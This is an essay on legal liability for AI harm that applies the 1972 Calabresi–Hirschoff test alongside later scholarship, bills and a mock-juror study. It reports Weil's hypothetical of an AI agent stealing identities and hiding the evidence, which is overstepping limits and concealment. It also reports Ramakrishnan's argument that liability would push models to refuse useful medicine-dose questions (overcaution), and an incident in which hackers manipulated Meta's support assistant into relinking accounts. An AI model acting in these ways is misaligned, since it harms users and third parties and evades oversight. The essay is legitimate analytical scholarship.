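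If a liable developer recovers the cost of liability by charging every customer the same fee, careful customers subsidise careless ones, and the fee gives a deployer no reason to stop using the model dangerously. Making the developer liable for dangerous uses works well only if it can find out about them and charge those deployers more or refuse to supply them.

### Four kinds of accident

The case for holding the developer liable is clearest when a failure is common to every deployment. Suppose a hosted model misplaces the decimal point in drug doses at every hospital that uses it. Each hospital sees one or two errors and may put them down to bad luck. The developer can compare complaints from all its customers and correct the model once. The answer may change if the developer has issued a correction and a hospital running its own copy hasn't installed it. Buiten and colleagues would count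 a failure to install an update against the user. The 1972 test gives the same result if the hospital knew what the update was for and could easily have installed it.

The second case is a risky integration, where the danger comes from what the deployer connects the model to. In April 2026, according to an incident record that Allmendinger and colleagues reproduce, hackers took over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. Meta was both developer and deployer, so there was no need to decide which of the two should bear the loss. If another company had supplied the model, that company would have known that people can manipulate chatbots, but only Meta would have known that this one could change an account's email address, and Meta could have required another identity check. In that case, the loss should fall on the deployer,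 unless the developer had marketed its model for that job.

In cases of deliberate misuse, the user seems the obvious party to hold liable, because someone who sets out to commit fraud knows what he is doing and could choose not to do it. But victims often can't find him, or he can't pay. Allmendinger and colleagues classed 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents as malicious use, and in 1,706 of those they could not identify a company that had provided or deployed the system either.

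When the fraudster is out of reach but the company is known, either the company or the victim must bear the loss. Spier and Van Loo (2025) examined a similar choice for online platforms. They argued that economics does not justify a broad shield against liability, because platforms can profit from bad actors and can use automated monitoring to prevent harm. The argument also applies to a developer that hosts its model and can see the requests, but hardly to one whose model runs on a stranger's computer. Even a hosting developer can't catch every misuse, since a request for a fraudulent email may look just like a request for an honest one. As Calabresi and Hirschoff said of manufacturers' instructions, companies forbid many uses they fully expect, so a ban in the terms of use shouldn't decide who is liable.

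For the fourth case, harm to a third-party victim, Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous car with a patient who doesn't know that her hospital is using AI on her. The patient can neither weigh the risk nor avoid it. Under the 1972 rule for third parties, she can recover from either the hospital or the developer if both were better placed than she was to weigh and avoid the risk. The driver's position is less clear, because his choice makes him the better judge only if he understood the risk and had a reasonable alternative. A pedestrian hit by the car is in much the same position as the patient.

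This analysis assumes that the victim has a claim and that a court can value it in money. Ajunwa, writing in Jotwell, doubts that product liability can do this for damage to reputation, and fears that developers will "break things and pay damages later". The 1972 test deliberately lets a company pay damages and carry on, except where the law prohibits the conduct outright. The objection is strongest where damages are lower than the harm, because the company then weighs the cost of precautions against too small a sum, even if the court has held the right company liable.

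### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A developer supplies a model to 200 deployers, each of which faces an expected loss of $5,000 a year from the same fault. The developer could fix the fault for a total of $300,000 a year, which would remove 80% of the losses. Alternatively, each deployer could spend $4,000 a year to have an employee approve the model's decisions, which would remove 90% of whatever losses remained.

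| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining losses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer's fix | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Approval step at every deployer | $800,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Both | $1,100,000 | $20,000 | $1,120,000 |

The fix alone is best. If the developer bears the losses, it will spend $300,000 to save $800,000. If the deployers bear them, no single deployer will pay for a fix that saves it only $4,000. Each will instead adopt the approval step, which costs $4,000 and saves $4,500, and the total cost will be $900,000. The deployers could do better by paying the developer $1,500 each for the fix, but they would need to know that the fix was possible and trust the developer to carry it out.

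Now suppose one deployer connects the model to its payment system, which raises its expected loss to $50,000. The developer's fix reduces this to $10,000. An approval step would still cost $4,000, but it would now save another $9,000, so this deployer should adopt it. The step would save each of the other deployers only $900 after the fix.

If the developer also had to bear the payment losses, the deployer would have no reason to spend the $4,000, and the developer might not know about the connection. If the deployer bears those losses, it will add the approval step. The developer will still make the fix, because it saves $796,000 across the other 199 deployers.

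Without having to calculate any of this, a court applying the 1972 test would ask who could have noticed and corrected a fault spread over 200 businesses, and who knew about the payment connection and could have put a person in charge of approvals. But it would have to treat payment accidents as a separate category, which would be harder to justify if the developer had encouraged its customers to make such connections.

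Buiten and colleagues show how much more a court needs to know under a fault rule. In their example, reasonable care would have kept the chance of a €1 million failure to 1%, but the company ran a risk of 5%. If the company is liable only for the excess risk, the court would award €800,000 after a failure. In theory, the company takes the same care as if it had to pay the full €1 million. But the court must know both percentages, which is difficult when failures are rare and each harms many people at once.

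### When one precaution isn't enough

In the worked example, the fix and the approval step each reduce losses independently. Buiten and colleagues also modelled two simpler situations in which a court can't tell which of two parties failed to take care. In one, either party's precaution is enough to reduce the risk, while in the other both are necessary, as with a self-driving car that needs reliable sensors as well as working software.

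If either party's precaution would be enough, splitting the loss between them can discourage both from taking a worthwhile one. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a €1 million accident from 5% to 3%, making it worth €20,000. A party that bears half the loss gains only €10,000 from the precaution, and won't take it if it costs €15,000. Buiten and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which type of party will be liable. If the two parties can bargain at low cost, they will assign the precaution to whichever can take it for less. This is close to Calabresi's thought experiment about bribes. The 1972 test matters most where such bargaining would be difficult.

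If both precautions are necessary, each party's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose each must spend €8,000 to bring about the same reduction in risk. If the loss is split equally, each saves €10,000, so both will act if they trust each other to do so. If one party doubts that the other will act, it will do nothing, since one precaution alone achieves nothing. If one precaution costs €4,000 and the other €14,000, taking both is still worthwhile, but the second party won't act because its precaution costs more than the €10,000 it would save.

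Buiten and colleagues go further and conclude that when the parties can choose how much care to take, even identical parties will take too little unless damages exceed the harm. Their derivation compares the parties' behaviour with an ideal that counts only one party's spending. If the ideal counts both parties' spending, splitting damages equally gives identical parties the right incentive, provided each trusts the other. The problem does arise when the parties' costs differ, or when each party's care is of some use without the other's.

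One of their remedies is to make each party pay for all of the extra risk. With the same chances of 5% and 3%, each would pay €400,000 after an accident, which adds up to less than the €1 million of harm. This again requires the court to know both percentages. They also suggest holding a party fully liable if it can't prove that it took care. This may be more practical for AI, because software can keep records of tests, updates and human approvals.

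The 1972 test puts the whole loss on one party, so when both must act, that party has to get the other's help. A developer can do this through a contract with a bank, for example by requiring an approval step and inspecting the records. It cannot enforce such terms against someone who downloaded its model anonymously.

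## Strict liability against fault and defect rules for AI harm

Under the 1972 test, the best-placed party pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Many writers on AI would accept that a developer or deployer is often better placed than the person its system injures, but they disagree about whether that party should pay when it did nothing wrong.

### Physical and financial harm

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), Kyle Logue proposed that the makers and deployers of AI systems pay for every physical injury arising from the systems' use, whether or not anyone was careless. He would introduce this form of enterprise liability through a federal statute similar to workers' compensation. Officials would decide claims using a fixed schedule of benefits, and victims could no longer sue under state law for the same injuries.

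Logue sets three conditions:

1. The AI business is the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider". Of the parties who would respond to the threat of liability, it can reduce the cost of accidents most cheaply.
2. Consumers don't respond to that threat. They misjudge risks, and their health and disability insurers charge them the same whatever AI products they use, so they have no financial reason to choose safer ones.
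3. Insurers can cover the risk that remains, because it strikes people separately and not all at once. The business can then include the cost of cover in its price.

Calabresi and Hirschoff considered who could act on a comparison of costs, so they would not have left the loss with a well-informed tool user whose health insurer covered it. Logue extends this reasoning to consumers in general. He rules them out as bearers of the loss before comparing anyone's costs, so even a user who understood the danger and had a good alternative would be compensated. That user might bear the loss himself under the 1972 test.

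Logue may go too far in treating consumers as impossible to deter. Health insurance pays the hospital bill but can't restore a lost leg, so people still try to avoid injuries. His second condition is more convincing when users can't see the danger, as with a medical AI whose errors look like sound advice.

The third condition has no counterpart in the 1972 test, and it is why Logue treats financial AI differently. An AI adviser that recommends a sensible mix of shares can still lose its clients' money in a crash. All the clients lose at once, so insurers can't spread the loss, and enterprise liability would make the adviser liable for market losses it doesn't control. For financial and legal AI, Logue would rely on a heightened duty of care and duties of loyalty, with strict liability only for failures to carry out a task correctly. The 1972 test often gives a similar result, because an investor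 who understands the market risk can decide how much of it to take.

The same condition limits Logue's proposal for physical harm, because the losses are no longer separate if one faulty update makes thousands of cars crash on the same day. His proposal also holds both manufacturers and deployers responsible, so someone would still have to decide how to divide the cost between them.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Mark Geistfeld argues that strict liability can leave customers worse off because most victims already have insurance. If an AI company must also insure against their injuries, its customers pay for cover twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of the product. For example, if strict liability prevents $20 of injuries per customer each year but adds $40 in insurance costs, customers are worse off even though the product is safer.

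Geistfeld's objection is weaker for pedestrians and other third-party victims, who don't pay the higher price. A compensation scheme like Logue's could also avoid some of the duplication if its benefits replaced health insurance payments instead of adding to them. Whether strict liability is the better rule depends on how many injuries it would prevent, which is hard to predict for a new technology.

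### Misuse and benefits the developer doesn't capture

Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers and others build many different products. Ramakrishnan first considers a rule that would make developers pay for all misuse. Suppose a beginner learns enough programming from a model to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay merely because it released the model. He thinks the same is true if a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. A foundation model has so many possible uses that its developer can't foresee, or easily insure against, all the ways others might misuse or alter it.

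The 1972 test doesn't require developers to pay in these cases either. The university, unlike the developer, knew how it was changing the model. The developer could hardly have known which of its programming students would become a thief, so it may have been no better placed than the wallet's owner to prevent the theft.

Ramakrishnan's economic argument is harder to answer. A developer usually receives only part of the benefit its model creates. Let *r* be what it earns from a capability, *b* the capability's total value to everyone, and *h* the harm it is likely to cause. Leaving aside running costs, the capability is worth offering if

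b > h

but a developer that must pay for all the harm will offer it only if

r > h

Strict liability removes useful capabilities when *h* lies between *r* and *b*. Suppose answers about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine are worth $10 million a year, earn the developer $1 million and lead to $3 million of harm because some users take overdoses. A strictly liable developer will train its model to refuse such questions. Under negligence, the developer could keep answering them if courts found the answers justified, because it would not have to pay for the harm.

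This is a serious problem for the 1972 test because the developer decides whether to withdraw the answers, but users bear most of the loss if it does.

One reply to Ramakrishnan's argument draws on *Powell v. Fall* (1880), in which an English court held that an activity that can't pay for its damage ought to stop. Ramakrishnan answers that liability also affects many smaller choices, such as which markets to enter and which questions a model refuses, and that it has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. Another reply is to subsidise developers for the benefits they don't capture, much as Calabresi and Hirschoff suggested for drugs. But a developer with a general subsidy would still have the same reason to block a risky answer. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and Ramakrishnan doubts that this is practical.

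Defenders of strict liability can reply that negligence gets the medicine example right only if the court can tell that the benefits exceed the harm. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that developers are far better placed than regulators to weigh the two, and that they will use their knowledge if they must pay for harm even after following best practice. Calabresi and Hirschoff made essentially the same argument against the Hand test in 1972.

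Developers also don't pay for all of the harm. Ramakrishnan himself notes that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove which downloadable model the attacker used. If the harm developers don't pay for is as large as the benefits they don't capture, strict liability won't make them too cautious. Both amounts are hard to measure, so the argument from benefits supports exempting particular capabilities better than it supports rejecting strict liability altogether.

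### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil would treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable models) as one of the dangerous and uncommon activities, such as blasting, that already carry strict liability in American law. This approach doesn't depend on finding the best-placed party.

Weil thinks that courts in negligence cases, as in Shavell's driving example, too rarely consider whether the activity was worth doing at all. He expects them to ask AI developers only whether they followed established safety practices, even though those practices may be inadequate. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can already find a company negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and that releasing a dangerous model is a similar decision. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

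Ramakrishnan also doubts that the doctrine fits. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be too common to qualify. A legislature could remove both obstacles, but it would still have to draw a line between, for example, a model that can attack a power grid by itself and one that finds weaknesses in software. Ramakrishnan thinks this would require the same judgments about risk as negligence does.

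A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make the developer of a frontier model strictly liable if the model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deployers would be exempt from this strict liability but could still be sued for negligence, and developers could not use contracts to make others indemnify them. Like the rule for blasters, the bill assigns liability in advance for a whole category of cases. It departs from the 1972 test when a deployer creates the danger, for instance by connecting a model to a power grid without safeguards.

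The two sides are closer when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a teenager to kill himself. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from the behaviour alone. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) describes a Rhode Island bill he helped design. Under the bill, the developer would pay if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The 1972 test would probably also make the developer liable here, since nobody else had reason to expect the danger.

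### Ignorance and insolvency

A developer that tests its model for dangers creates evidence that it knew about them. A plaintiff can use this evidence to seek punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the defendant. Ramakrishnan fears that liability will therefore discourage developers from investigating risks. Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, because punitive damages would still be available.

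Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could encourage developers to publish a model's weights, since a developer that hosts the model keeps records that may link it to an attack. Negligence gives developers a reason not to publish, because publishing makes a jury more likely to find them careless. This matters for the 1972 Calabresi–Hirschoff test, which relies on the party it holds liable to look for safer methods. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough and that independent experts or officials must check how developers investigate risks.

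Very large harms create another difficulty, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The first three columns below are his figures, and the other two are calculated from them. The last column adds the cost of the safety measures to the company's expected loss of assets.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected cost to a strictly liable developer |
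| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but a strictly liable developer will choose the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a reason to do more, because a careful developer may escape liability altogether. On his own figures, this solves only part of the problem. If courts require the advanced measures, the developer will take them, because they cost $50 million and it expects to lose $60 million with the basic ones. If courts require the comprehensive measures, it will still choose the basic ones and risk its $5 billion.

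Weil would use punitive damages to deal with insolvency. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for the larger risk as well. If there are 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the maximum insurable loss, but if there are only ten, they can cover one only ten times as large.

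In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) prefers the model used for nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a cap well above what they could pay on their own, and would have to carry insurance. In the example above, if the insurance covered the full $200 billion and the premium equalled the expected harm, the comprehensive measures would be the cheapest choice at $400 million in total. But the insurer would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from little or no data. Trout expects insurers to do this by modelling causes and inspecting developers, as nuclear insurers do with power plants. Making only developers liable would simplify insurance but give deployers less reason to take care.

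### Laws and bills

*Untangling AI Liability* (Kenneth Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) rejects a single rule for all AI harm. It favors negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) likewise notes that an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose different risks. The 1972 test can accommodate these differences because the best-placed party varies by category. However, legislators have mostly chosen rules based on fault or defects.

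| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Basis of liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products released from 9 December 2026 | Defect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Relative fault |
| California AB 316 | Enacted in 2025 | None; it removes a defence |
| US AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | Mainly defect |

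The EU's revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, which broadly means that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from any of them (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026).

What counts as a defect, the question that prompted the 1972 article, is also hard to decide for AI. Current American law defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended, and Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns of a "perfection tax" under this definition. An airbag that inflates as specified but injures someone has not malfunctioned. But if a developer's stated goal is "do not crash", every crash departs from what it intended, however carefully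 it designed the system. The developer would then be liable for every failure of a safety measure it chose to add.

Defect rules also leave gaps. Ramakrishnan points out that American product liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. If someone stole a model from a careless developer and used it to kill people, product liability would not apply, but negligence would. The 1972 test would also apply, because it doesn't depend on a sale.

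Colorado's law covers discrimination claims about important decisions that automated systems have materially influenced. Developers and deployers share responsibility according to their relative fault, so a developer that was best placed to prevent the discrimination but did nothing wrong would pay nothing. California's AB 316 is narrower still. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the statute prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence, but it doesn't settle how they should share the loss.

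US courts have not settled whether AI is a product. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) reports that they traditionally treated software as a service, but that recent decisions have moved toward treating it as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court held that a chatbot was a product.

The AI LEAD Act would set a nationwide rule on liability for AI harm. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025. It was still a proposal when Ramakrishnan's article appeared in 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Under the bill, developers could face claims over defective designs and inadequate warnings. According to the National Law Review, deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court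 to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. A deployer's liability would therefore depend partly on whether the developer can pay, which is a different question from who could best have prevented the harm.

A separate draft from March 2026 is closer to a fault rule. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes it as imposing a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm.

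### How mock jurors divide the blame

Rules based on relative fault require someone to assign each party a percentage of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this in an online experiment with 199 Americans. Each participant read two of four stories, which were about a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, then divided it again after learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault.

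In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. When they could no longer assign fault to the AI, its share often did not go to the deployer. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. If the loss were $100,000 and the victim's compensation were reduced by his share of fault, the most he could recover would fall from $90,000 to $75,000.

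In 71 of the 97 answers (73%) in which participants had blamed the AI, they moved at least part of its share to the victim, the user or both. Some of this is arithmetic, since the other parties' percentages rise when one party drops out. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift away from the deployer in 26 of 95 answers (27%). These figures don't show that the participants were wrong, because a deployer doesn't necessarily deserve all of the AI's blame.

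The last round tested legal thresholds. Under some American rules, a victim who is at least 50% at fault recovers nothing, or a defendant who is at least 51% at fault may also have to pay the other defendant's share. A random two thirds of participants learned about one of four threshold rules, and the rest learned about rules without thresholds. Everyone saw a calculator that converted their percentages into money.

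Few participants changed their answers enough to cross a threshold. Those who had learned about the threshold did so in 10 of 258 answers, and the comparison group did so in 3 of 131. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the victim's claim, without mentioning the rule. Across all four rules, learning about a threshold made an outcome favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a clear effect.

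Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest allowing a victim to recover full damages from any deployer or user who failed to take reasonable care. They doubt that juries would abuse this rule by inventing fault. The experiment gives that view only modest support, because real jurors deliberate together and many of the answers were not close to a threshold. The proposal wouldn't help a victim to whom jurors had shifted the AI's share of the blame. The experiment also doesn't show how people would divide fault between a developer and a deployer, because its stories didn't separate them.

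The participants were better at ranking the parties than at giving them consistent percentages of fault. They had also answered questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. In the second round, when these answers ranked one party above another, participants gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of cases. When the answers about two parties were identical, participants gave them shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought a court could compare two parties more easily than it could put figures on costs. The experiment gives their view some indirect support, although the participants were judging fault and not who was best placed to decide.
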